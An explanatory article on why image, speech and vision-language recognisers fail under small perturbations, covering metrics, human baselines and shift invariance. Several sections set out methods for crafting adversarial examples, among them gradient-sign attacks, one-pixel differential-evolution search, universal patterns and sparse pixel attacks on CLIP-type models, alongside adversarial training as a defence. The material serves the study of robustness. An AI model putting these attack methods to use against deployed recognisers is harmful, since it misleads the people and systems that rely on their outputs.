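# Why recognition models fail on small pixel changes, motion blur, homophones and puns

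## How a recogniser reaches an answer and how its fragility is measured

A recogniser is a trained model that maps an image, a sound or a text to a label, a transcript or an interpretation. Recognisers sort photographs on a phone, turn dictation into text and identify the topic of a typed question. The best ones match or outperform people on clean test material. But a few altered pixels, a sideways shift of one pixel or blur from a moving object can change the answer. A speech recogniser can confuse two words that sound alike, and a language model can miss the second meaning on which a pun depends.

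A perturbation is a change to the input that should not alter the correct answer. Whether it causes an error depends on how the recogniser computes its answer from the input, which differs for pictures, speech and text.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A typical image classifier takes 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. The list for ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of the older experiments, has 1,000 labels. The label with the highest score is the top answer.

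A stack of layers produces the scores. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small grids of weights across the picture and records how well the picture matches them at every position. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers work on the output of the earlier ones and respond to parts such as an eye or a wheel. To save computation, some layers keep only every second or third value, which is called stride, or subsampling. At the end, many networks average each map of responses over the whole picture and convert the averages into scores. A training program adjusts the weights over more than a million labelled photographs so that the correct label scores higher.

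Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, replaced most of this machinery. Their Vision Transformer cuts the picture into squares (196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels for a picture of the usual size), turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers), and mixes information between the vectors in successive layers. Vision-language models feed the output of a similar encoder into a language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one in which a small network merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into a single visual token. The language model takes these tokens together with the user's question and writes a reply. Because these models don't choose from a fixed list of labels, experimenters who want to count changed answers tend to ask questions with only a few possible replies, such as yes or no.

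### From sound to a transcript

When someone says "The sail was torn" into a microphone, Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, starts from 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), it computes the energy in 80 frequency bands for each 25-millisecond window of sound, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. The result is a spectrogram, a kind of picture of the sound. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of it into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

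At each step the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives this probability as P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, h) (omitting its term for task instructions), where h is the encoded sound and y₁ … yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already produced. The transcript therefore depends on both the sound and which words usually follow which. Radford and colleagues intended this. They trained Whisper with earlier stretches of transcript as extra input, hoping the model would use them to resolve unclear audio.

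A prior is how probable a model holds a word or label to be before it weighs the sound or image at hand. Bayes' rule shows where it enters:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

If the sound fits two words equally well, the first factor is the same for both and the prior determines the answer. Older speech systems computed the factors with separately trained components: an acoustic model, a pronunciation lexicon and a language model (*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, 2025). Whisper combines the factors in one network, so nobody can read the prior directly. The newest systems use a full language model as the decoder. In *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition*, for example, Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara (2026) connected an audio encoder to Qwen3.5-2B, a general language model, through a small "projector" that converts the sound vectors into the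 kind of vector the language model takes as input.

### From text to an interpretation

A written sentence skips the acoustics. Take "The crane stood in the water." A tokeniser splits it into tokens and looks up a stored vector for each. The vector for "crane" is at first the same whether the writer meant the bird or the machine. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer blocks, and each block has two parts, which *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) sets out briefly: an attention layer that gathers information across tokens, and a feed-forward layer that processes each token by itself. After some blocks the vector for "crane" carries traces of "stood" and "water", and these make the bird more likely. (Not certain. Harbours have cranes too.)

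An experimenter has to infer the model's interpretation, because it is not stored as a finished object. One way is to train a final layer that scores a list of labels, much as in an image classifier. The other is to ask the model a question and judge its answer.

### Boundaries and training data

A picture stored as 150,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 150,000 dimensions. The recogniser divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where the top answer changes. A perturbation moves the point, and the answer changes if the point crosses a boundary.

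When the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, the answers that flip tend to be near-ties, where two options had almost the same score to begin with. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports tests of this kind on language models. If one draws an item that flipped and an item that did not, the flipped one had the smaller gap between its two leading options about 85% of the time. Changes to images seem to follow this pattern less closely. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. A shift of two pixels turned "yes" into "no", and across other small shifts the probability of "yes" made large jumps instead of staying near one half, as one might expect for a near-tie. Part of the explanation may be that a shift that looks small can change the input a great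 deal, since moving a picture full of sharp edges by two pixels changes nearly all of its pixel values.

Training places the boundaries, and it can place them well only where it had examples. The training distribution is the range of inputs in the training data and how often each kind occurs. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers on recordings outside it. Wav2Vec2-large, a 2020 model with no language model, got 1.79% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. Its developers had tuned it on the training part of that collection. On mobile recordings of American speakers, it got 32.15% wrong. The error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which uses a language model as its decoder, rose from 1.60% to 4.73%. A strong prior probably helped, but the two systems also differ in their encoders and training audio, so the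 comparison cannot isolate the prior's effect.

Developers widen the training distribution with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data with the original labels. Random crops and mirror images are the standard choice for photographs. A network trained on the same dog at many positions should learn that position does not matter. Azulay and Weiss (2018) concluded in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that convolutional networks learn this only for pictures much like those in the training set. Augmentation works far better when it uses the same distortion as the test. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a large Vision Transformer on six artificial distortions, and its accuracy on pictures rebuilt as mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. They did this to test whether the distorted pictures still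 held enough information for a correct answer, not to offer a cure, and they suspected that the retrained model used cues no person would use.

### Four situations that look alike

Four quite different things can stand behind a wrong answer, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

An adversary may search for a change to the input that makes a particular recogniser fail. For example, a program can adjust the pixels of a dog photograph a little at a time until the recogniser's top answer is "cat". The result, called an adversarial example, shows the worst case for changes within a given size limit.

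An experimenter can also apply one fixed change to every input, such as a shift of one pixel. Azulay and Weiss count how often the same small shift does harm, and stress that they do not search for a harmful one.

Motion blur occurs when a camera moves during the exposure, without any adversary or experimenter altering the image. Unlike a shift, blur can destroy detail, so at some strength the image no longer contains enough information to determine the right answer.

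An input can also be ambiguous without being altered. "Sail" and "sale" sound the same, so even a perfect recording fits both words, and only the context can show which one the speaker meant.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gives formulas for the first three. Here, f(x) is the recogniser's answer to input x, and y is the correct answer.

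- Adversarial robustness is the smallest value that P(f(x + δ) = y) takes over all changes δ below a set size.
- Corruption robustness is the average of P(f(c(x)) = y) over corruptions c, such as blur or snow, weighted by how often they occur.
- Perturbation robustness is the average of P(f(ε(x)) = f(x)) over small everyday changes ε.

The last formula contains no y. It compares the recogniser's outputs before and after the change, so a recogniser that makes the same mistake both times scores perfectly. None of the three formulas fits homophones, because they all assume that the input has one correct answer.

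The same kind of change can belong to different cases depending on how it is chosen and what the model was trained on. Shifting an image by a few pixels is harmless in itself, but an attacker who tries every shift up to 16 pixels and keeps the worst is running an adversarial search. For classifiers trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, blur is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data the model meets in use. Li and colleagues point out, however, that image collections gathered from the web contain many blurred images. For a model trained on such a collection, a blurred test image may not be a distribution shift.

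### Counting the failures

The accuracy drop is the share of correct answers on clean inputs minus the share on perturbed ones. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose top answer changes after a given perturbation. The accuracy drop can be zero even if every top answer changes, as long as equal numbers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Say a model labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. After a small shift, 10 of the 80 go from right to wrong and 10 of the other 20 go from wrong to right. Accuracy is 80% before and after, so the accuracy drop is zero, but 20 answers have changed, which is a flip rate of 20%. If 5 of the 10 photographs labelled wrongly both times also get a different wrong label, the flip rate is 25% and accuracy is still 80%.

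A language model's average accuracy can stay the same while its chance of answering individual questions correctly changes. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1's average accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but its chance of getting a given question right rose or fell by 4.3 points on average. On the worst-hit tenth of questions, that chance fell by 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, at 2.4 and 10.0 points. Each model answered every question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without, so these figures are changes in probability, not flip rates. Zhang and colleagues also subtracted an estimate of the noise from random word choice, which changes some answers even when the input is identical.

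Published flip rates are defined in different ways, so they need checking before anyone compares them. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 altered versions of each picture, using shifts, crops, rescaling, rotations and overlaid text. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one test set, 7% of the altered versions changed the answer, but 36% of the pictures had at least one version that did. If the flips were spread at random, about 86% of the pictures would have had at least one, so the flips must be concentrated in a minority of pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich mostly compare each frame of a gradually changing sequence with the frame before it, and their "Flip Rate" is the result divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* notes that an item with one constant wrong answer never flips, so a low flip rate means little unless accuracy is also reported.

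Transcripts need another measure because a long one is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. If "The sail was torn" comes out as "The sale was torn", two of 17 characters are wrong, counting spaces, or about 12%. The word error rate does the same with words, giving one in four, or 25%. Magoshi and colleagues use the character error rate for Japanese and Chinese because neither language marks where words end. Either rate can exceed 100% because extra text counts as error, and this matters in practice. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed a sentence about an unpopular officer as "the 1st day of" repeated over and over.

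Both rates also count harmless differences of style as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardising features such as contractions cut the word error rate by up to half on several datasets. Neither rate gives extra weight to an error that changes the meaning.

### Why people have to take the test too

An error counts as brittleness only if a person in the same position would have got it right. This hardly needs an experiment for a one-pixel shift, since Azulay and Weiss could not tell their pairs of images apart by looking at them. Intuition is a poor guide for stronger changes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human answers to photographs distorted in 65 combinations of type and strength. People did better than chance in 54 of them. There is no good evidence that anyone could recognise the objects in the other 11, so a model's errors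 there should not count as brittleness. Each combination had only four participants, so the exact count deserves some caution.

Models can also recognise distorted pictures better than people do. Li and colleagues showed their distorted pictures to 19 volunteers in a darkened laboratory, for two and a half seconds each, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. The best models matched the best volunteer on some distortions and were far ahead on others, such as when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the object. A large drop in a model's accuracy on those pictures shows that they are hard, but not that the model is more fragile than a person.

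Giving people and models the same test can also mislead. Radford and colleagues note that people usually take a test without having practised for it, while a model has often trained on thousands of examples from the same source. On LibriSpeech, an earlier estimate put human transcribers' word error rate at 5.8%, and by 2021 the best system had reached 1.4%. But models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a person on it made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. People and models also need the same context for ambiguous inputs. A listener who hears "sail" cut out of its sentence can only guess whether the word is "sail" or "sale", so a recogniser's wrong guess on that clip is not evidence of brittleness.

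## Pixel values changed by an adversary

A program that searches for an adversarial example can use the recogniser's label scores to tell promising changes from useless ones. If a change lowers the probability of "dog" from 90% to 80%, the recogniser still answers "dog", but the program can use the drop to choose what to try next.

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient, which gives how fast the score would change with a small increase in any one of the roughly 150,000 input numbers. An attacker without the weights can only try changes and see the resulting scores. Researchers also set different limits on the changes. Some allow a tiny change to every pixel, and others allow changes of any size to a handful of pixels.

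### The first searches

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search as an optimisation problem. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest change r for which the network labels x + r as l, with every pixel value staying between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

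c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is large when the network gives label l a low probability, so the second term pushes the picture towards the wrong label, while the first keeps the change small. The value of c was then adjusted to find the smallest possible change that still produced label l.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports a search for small pixel changes that make a network mislabel a picture. The search succeeded for every picture tried on every network studied. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs shown in the paper as "ostrich".

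Random noise does far less harm than pixel changes chosen by an adversary. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, an adversarial distortion of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of strength 1, about sixteen times greater, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the answers were still correct.

Some of Szegedy and colleagues' results don't fit well with their view that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" close to each image, which random sampling would almost never hit. Digits altered to fool one two-layer network also fooled a narrower one 20.3% of the time. Random noise of strength 0.1, though stronger than those alterations, never fooled the narrower network, and noise of strength 0.3 did so only 5% of the time. Digits altered to fool the narrower network fooled the wider one 6.6% of the time. It isn't obvious why two separately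 trained networks would have pockets in the same places.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation. A linear score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε, every change raises the score. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The total therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny.

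A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. In this example, each input has a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01.

- Changing every input by one brightness step (1/255) in the worst direction moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9.
- Changing every input by the same amount with random signs typically moves it by about 0.015. Most of the effects cancel, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs (√150,528 ≈ 388).
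- Changing one pixel completely, from black to white, alters three inputs and moves the score by at most 3 × 0.01 = 0.03.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), and the network starts out 95% sure of "dog". The worst-case pattern lowers the probability of "dog" to about 5%, while the random pattern and the single pixel each leave it at about 94.9%. This gap comes from the direction of the change rather than its size, since the faint pattern has a length of about 1.5 and the single pixel about 1.7, measured as straight-line distance in the space of pixel values.

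A deep network is not linear, but its designers build it largely from nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore work on a deep one. Their fast gradient sign method computes the change in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each component and moves the corresponding pixel value by ε in that direction.

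On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this crude method made a maxout network (a design from 2013) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong with ε = 0.1. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues printed an example in which a change the size of a single brightness step altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

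Several of their results support the linear explanation over the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after the attack, so a model doesn't need to be deep to be vulnerable. When they moved a digit further along the attack direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε instead of appearing at isolated points. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped (91.1% errors), so the cause is unlikely to be the quirks of individual networks.

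The account also suggests why an attack made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on the same task should end up with similar weights, and so with similar worst directions. When the maxout network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a strongly non-linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

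### One pixel

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that can change only one pixel, but by any amount. It needs no gradient, only the probabilities that the network returns.

The program used differential evolution, a general search method that improves a population of candidates over many rounds. In this attack, a candidate consists of five numbers: the column and row of a pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. The program starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it makes one "child" for every candidate by combining three members of the population, a, b and c, chosen at random:

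child = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

If their red values are 100, 180 and 60, the child's red value is 100 + 0.5 × 120 = 160. The program calculates the other four numbers the same way. It then puts the child's pixel into the picture, reads the network's probabilities, and keeps the child only if it does more damage than the parent it competes with. Early on, the candidates are far apart, so b − c is large and the children vary widely. Once the surviving candidates cluster around a harmful pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. The search runs for at most 100 rounds.

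Secondary accounts disagree about how often this worked, mainly because the paper went through several versions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a widely read survey, gives 70.97%. A later preprint has 68.36%, and the published version 67.97%. All three are averages over small CIFAR-10 pictures and say nothing about full-size photographs. The published paper gives these rates for each network:

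| Network | CIFAR-10, original test set | CIFAR-10, Kaggle test set | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 22.60% | 68.71% | not tested |
| Network in Network | 35.20% | 71.66% | not tested |
| VGG16 | 31.40% | 63.53% | not tested |
| AlexNet | not tested | not tested | 16.04% |

Each figure is the share of pictures for which the search found at least one pixel that produced a wrong label. The original CIFAR-10 column is the most informative because Su and colleagues attacked only pictures there that the network had labelled correctly. The Kaggle set, from a machine-learning competition site, contains rotated and blurred pictures and some that already had bad pixels. The attack on it included pictures that the networks had already mislabelled. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up study, counted only attacks on correctly labelled pictures.

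The ImageNet figure deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it comes from 105 photographs and one network from 2012, which labelled only 57.3% of its test pictures correctly. Su and colleagues also gave the search program no extra rounds, although a photograph of 227 by 227 pixels has about 50 times as many positions to search as an image of 32 by 32. A longer search might have found more harmful pixels, although a more accurate network might have had fewer to find.

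Even on small pictures, changing one pixel succeeds much less often than attacks that change more. In a comparison by Su and colleagues using the Network in Network model, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 35.20% of the pictures. An earlier attack that changed about 33 pixels succeeded on 97.89%, and the fast gradient sign method, which changes all 1,024, succeeded on 93.67%.

### What the linear account leaves out

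In the worked example, completely changing one pixel moves the score by at most 0.03, which changes the label only if two labels were almost tied. In an earlier version of their paper, Su and colleagues concluded that the cumulative effect of many small changes might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. Their result shows that another mechanism exists, but it doesn't count against the linear account of faint noise, since the two attacks can exploit different weaknesses.

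Near-ties probably explain part of the one-pixel result. On the Kaggle pictures, cats turned into dogs much more easily than into cars, as one would expect if pictures of cats lie close to the boundary with "dog". But near-ties can't explain all of it. Su and colleagues found a picture of a dog that single pixels could turn into any of the other nine classes, each time with nearly 100% confidence. A picture almost tied between ten labels would not get that close to certainty after a change worth 0.03.

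So some pixels must have far more influence than the equal weights in the example allow. In a real network, a pixel's effect depends on its position and on the rest of the picture, and the attacker can choose the most influential of 1,024 positions.

The size of the change at that pixel matters too. The successful attacks on the small pictures changed each colour value by an average of 123 to 145 brightness steps out of 255. A gradient describes how a network responds to slight changes around a given picture, and an isolated bright dot is far outside that range. The dot can activate units that had been at zero, and later layers combine their output with that of their neighbours, which spreads the local disturbance. This effect, which the linear approximation does not capture, seems the most likely source of the confident errors.

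Picture size also helps to explain why the attack did better on CIFAR-10, since one pixel is a larger part of a small picture. With the same weights of 0.01, a faint worst-case pattern on a 32 by 32 picture moves the score by 0.12, four times the effect of one pixel. On a 224 by 224 picture, the pattern has nearly 200 times the effect of one pixel.

Su and colleagues also tried pixels at random on the Kaggle set, and succeeded on 49.70% of the pictures with the all-convolutional network but on only 15.57% with VGG16. These results are hard to interpret as a measure of how common influential pixels are, because the paper mentions 100 random tries per picture in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another, and VGG16 had mislabelled 16.7% of the test set before anyone changed a pixel.

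### One pattern for many pictures

The attacks so far compute a new change for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the direction of a change matters more than the picture it starts from. If so, a change that works on one picture should often work on others. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) confirmed this with a single, barely visible pattern that, when added to a natural photograph, made a network mislabel it with high probability. The pattern also worked on networks other than the one used to compute it.

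A universal pattern removes most of the attacker's work, because they search for it only once. Adding it moves every photograph in the same direction, which can take most of them out of the correct region only if the decision boundaries near different photographs resemble one another.

Models that connect pictures with text have the same weakness. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *One Perturbation Is Enough*, attacked models trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. They trained a generator to produce universal patterns that push the vectors of matching pictures and captions apart. The patterns disrupted several such models on more than one kind of task.

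### Scattered pixels and patches

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) applied the few-pixel attack to vision-language models and tested whether the arrangement of the pixels matters. The study covered CLIP, AltCLIP, GroupViT and ALIGN, along with two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VAN-base, for comparison. Each vision-language model compares the vector of a picture with the vectors of a list of captions, such as "a photo of" followed by one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and picks the closest.

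For each model, Botocan and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that the model labelled correctly and changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels in each, again using differential evolution. The pixels could lie anywhere in some runs and had to form a row, column, diagonal or square patch in others. Sixteen pixels cover 0.02% to 0.03% of the picture.

The table gives the strongest results when the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label:

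| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Most effective arrangement of 16 pixels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 54% | patch | 74% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 56% | scattered | 68% |
| GroupViT | 32% | scattered | over 55% |
| AltCLIP | 70% | patch, by a small margin | almost 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 81% | scattered | up to 45% |
| VAN-base | 80% | scattered | about 25% |

When any wrong label counted as a success, the rates rose by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points for the vision-language models and by about 5 for the two classifiers. A patch of 16 pixels then fooled ALIGN on 99% of the pictures. Patches with random positions and colours fooled it on 85%, though the program could try up to 30,000 of them per picture. In the linear example, completely changing 16 pixels would move the score by at most 0.48, so these models, too, must give some pixels much more influence than others.

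Botocan and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of the changed pixels matters because of how each model processes the picture. CLIP's image encoder is a Vision Transformer that divides the picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels. Sixteen scattered pixels can affect sixteen squares, while a four-by-four patch can affect at most four. Attacks on CLIP succeeded on 68% of the pictures with scattered pixels and 50% with the patch. ALIGN has a convolutional encoder with three-by-three filters. The success rate of patch attacks on it rose most, from 58% to 71%, when the patch grew from two by two to three by three, the size of a filter.

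The idea doesn't fit all the results. ResNet-50 and VAN-base also use convolution, and both failed more often when the changed pixels were scattered. ALIGN is the only convolutional model among the four vision-language models, so something else about it could explain its result.

Botocan and colleagues also propose that vision-language models are more fragile because they weren't trained on a fixed list of labels. Their lower accuracy could also explain it. On unaltered pictures, the two classifiers were right about 80% of the time, and the vision-language models between 32% and 70%. A model that often errs is likely to have smaller margins even on the pictures it gets right, so a smaller change can flip its answer. GroupViT is an exception, since it had the lowest accuracy but resisted the attacks better than CLIP and ALIGN.

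The adversary changed the pixels after the picture had been resized to the model's input format. Changes to the original photograph could have a weaker effect, because resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. All four models date from 2021 or 2022 and choose among captions, so the success rates can't be assumed to hold for current models that write free answers.

### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples of its own. It is a form of data augmentation in which a search picks the altered copies, and the search starts afresh as the network changes. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation as a min-max problem:

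min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner part, the maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ within the limit ε that most raises the loss L for a given picture x. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights θ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average (E) over the training pictures. In practice, a program attacks a batch of pictures, adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked versions, and moves on to the next batch. The attack usually takes several small gradient steps instead of the single large step of the fast gradient sign method, and these extra steps make training much slower.

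For a linear score, the inner problem has an exact solution: the worst change lowers the correct answer's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 5.9 in the worked example. A picture is safe only if its score exceeds the boundary by more than that. Training can achieve this by raising the scores or shrinking the weights. Shrinking the weights means giving up many faint cues that are useful on ordinary pictures, which suggests why robustness might reduce accuracy. The theory of these "non-robust features" comes later, with the causes that the different failures share.

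Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on MNIST, using the fast gradient sign method to alter the digits. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the error rate on unaltered digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate on attacked digits at 86.2% at best. As the worked example shows, random signs hardly move the score, so training with them rarely includes a change that would cause an error.

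That improvement did not carry over to photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took the results of 186 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared them with those of ordinarily trained networks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit.

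| Pictures and limit on the change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

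CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The last column compares each model with an ordinary network of the same architecture. Bunzel could find such a network for all the ImageNet models but for fewer than half of the others, so the CIFAR figures are less certain. Against the best ordinary ImageNet classifier of any design, the mean loss is 17.9 points instead of 8.5, but much of that difference comes from better architectures and more training data.

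These are averages over models published from 2018 to 2024, and the best ones do considerably better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, a very wide network by Amini and colleagues, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, a large advance on the early defences. Changing 100 small photographs by roughly 3% of the brightness range would still make the model fail on about 18 that it had recognised. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.9% on unaltered pictures, 13 points behind the best ordinary classifier. The comparison ends in 2024, so later training methods may have narrowed the gap.

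Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better search might find harmful changes that the test missed. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, and found that many of the original claims were too high by over ten percentage points. All the robust accuracies in Bunzel's comparison come from AutoAttack, so they are more trustworthy than the figures in older papers.

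These figures hold only for the kind of change tested, however. A robust accuracy of 75% against changes of 8/255 doesn't guarantee the same accuracy when a single pixel goes from black to white, a change of 255/255. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* warns that a network that resists the usual attacks may be vulnerable to one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. A developer could in principle include one-pixel changes in the inner part of the min-max problem, but training would then require a search over positions and colours for every picture. Each such search took Su and colleagues more than 12,000 evaluations on average.

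## Shifting or resizing an image by one pixel

Shifting every photograph by the same one pixel changes a good share of a network's answers. This requires no search, whereas finding a single pixel whose alteration causes an error can take thousands of attempts. Such shifts also happen without an attacker, since a slightly unsteady hand moves the scene by more than a pixel, and so can software that crops a photograph before recognition.

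Azulay and Weiss measured the effect in the 2019 revision of their paper. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six trained networks, three from each of two software packages, Keras and PyTorch. They then changed each photograph by one pixel in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, scaled it to the network's input size, and did the same with a square one pixel further along the diagonal.
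- They shrank the photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, pasted it at a random place on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They repeated this with the black area filled in from the colours of nearby pixels.
- They left the pasted picture where it was and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

In the worst combinations of network and method, the flip rate approached 30%. Ordinary crops did much less harm.

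| Network | Package | Flip rate, crop | Flip rate, pasted on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The two versions of ResNet50 share a design, but their flip rates on crops differ by more than a factor of two, so a flip rate describes a particular trained network rather than its design. The crop figures are also the better guide to ordinary use, because these networks were trained on crops and not on small pictures surrounded by black. Azulay and Weiss accept this objection to the black-border test, but point out that a recogniser truly invariant to shifts would cope with unfamiliar pictures too.

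Near-ties between two labels can't explain all the flips. For the Keras version of ResNet50, the probability of the original top label changed by 9.3 percentage points on average when the pasted picture moved, and by 5.8 points with crops. If only near-ties had flipped, the average change could have been much smaller.

### Why convolution should help and how stride undoes it

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so when a wheel moves one pixel to the right, the wheel detector's strong response moves by the same amount. The final averaging over the whole picture should then cancel the shift, since an average doesn't depend on where the responses are. For this reason, Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed a forerunner of these networks in the 1980s, expected a shift to leave the final response unchanged.

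The argument fails when a layer uses stride. Suppose the wheel detector responds only when the wheel is exactly centred in its window, and the next layer keeps only the even positions. That layer keeps the response to a wheel at position 10 but discards it if the wheel shifts to position 11.

Richard Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) gives an example with max-pooling, an operation that replaces neighbouring values with the largest of them. Keeping the larger value of each pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. When the row shifts by one position, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, even though the pattern in the row is the same.

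The losses multiply when layers with stride are stacked. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2, one of their Keras networks, at 60 in each direction. Its averages are certain to stay unchanged only if the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 3,600. They also trained new classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of the answers from classifiers trained on early layers, and this share rose with depth.

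### When subsampling is safe

Stride does no harm if the values it discards can be worked out from those it keeps. This requires a sampling frequency at least twice the highest frequency in the signal, according to the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem. With a stride of 2, the finest pattern in a map of responses must take at least four positions to repeat. Finer detail causes aliasing, in which the samples look as if they came from a coarser pattern. Aliasing also makes fine stripes on a shirt shimmer on television.

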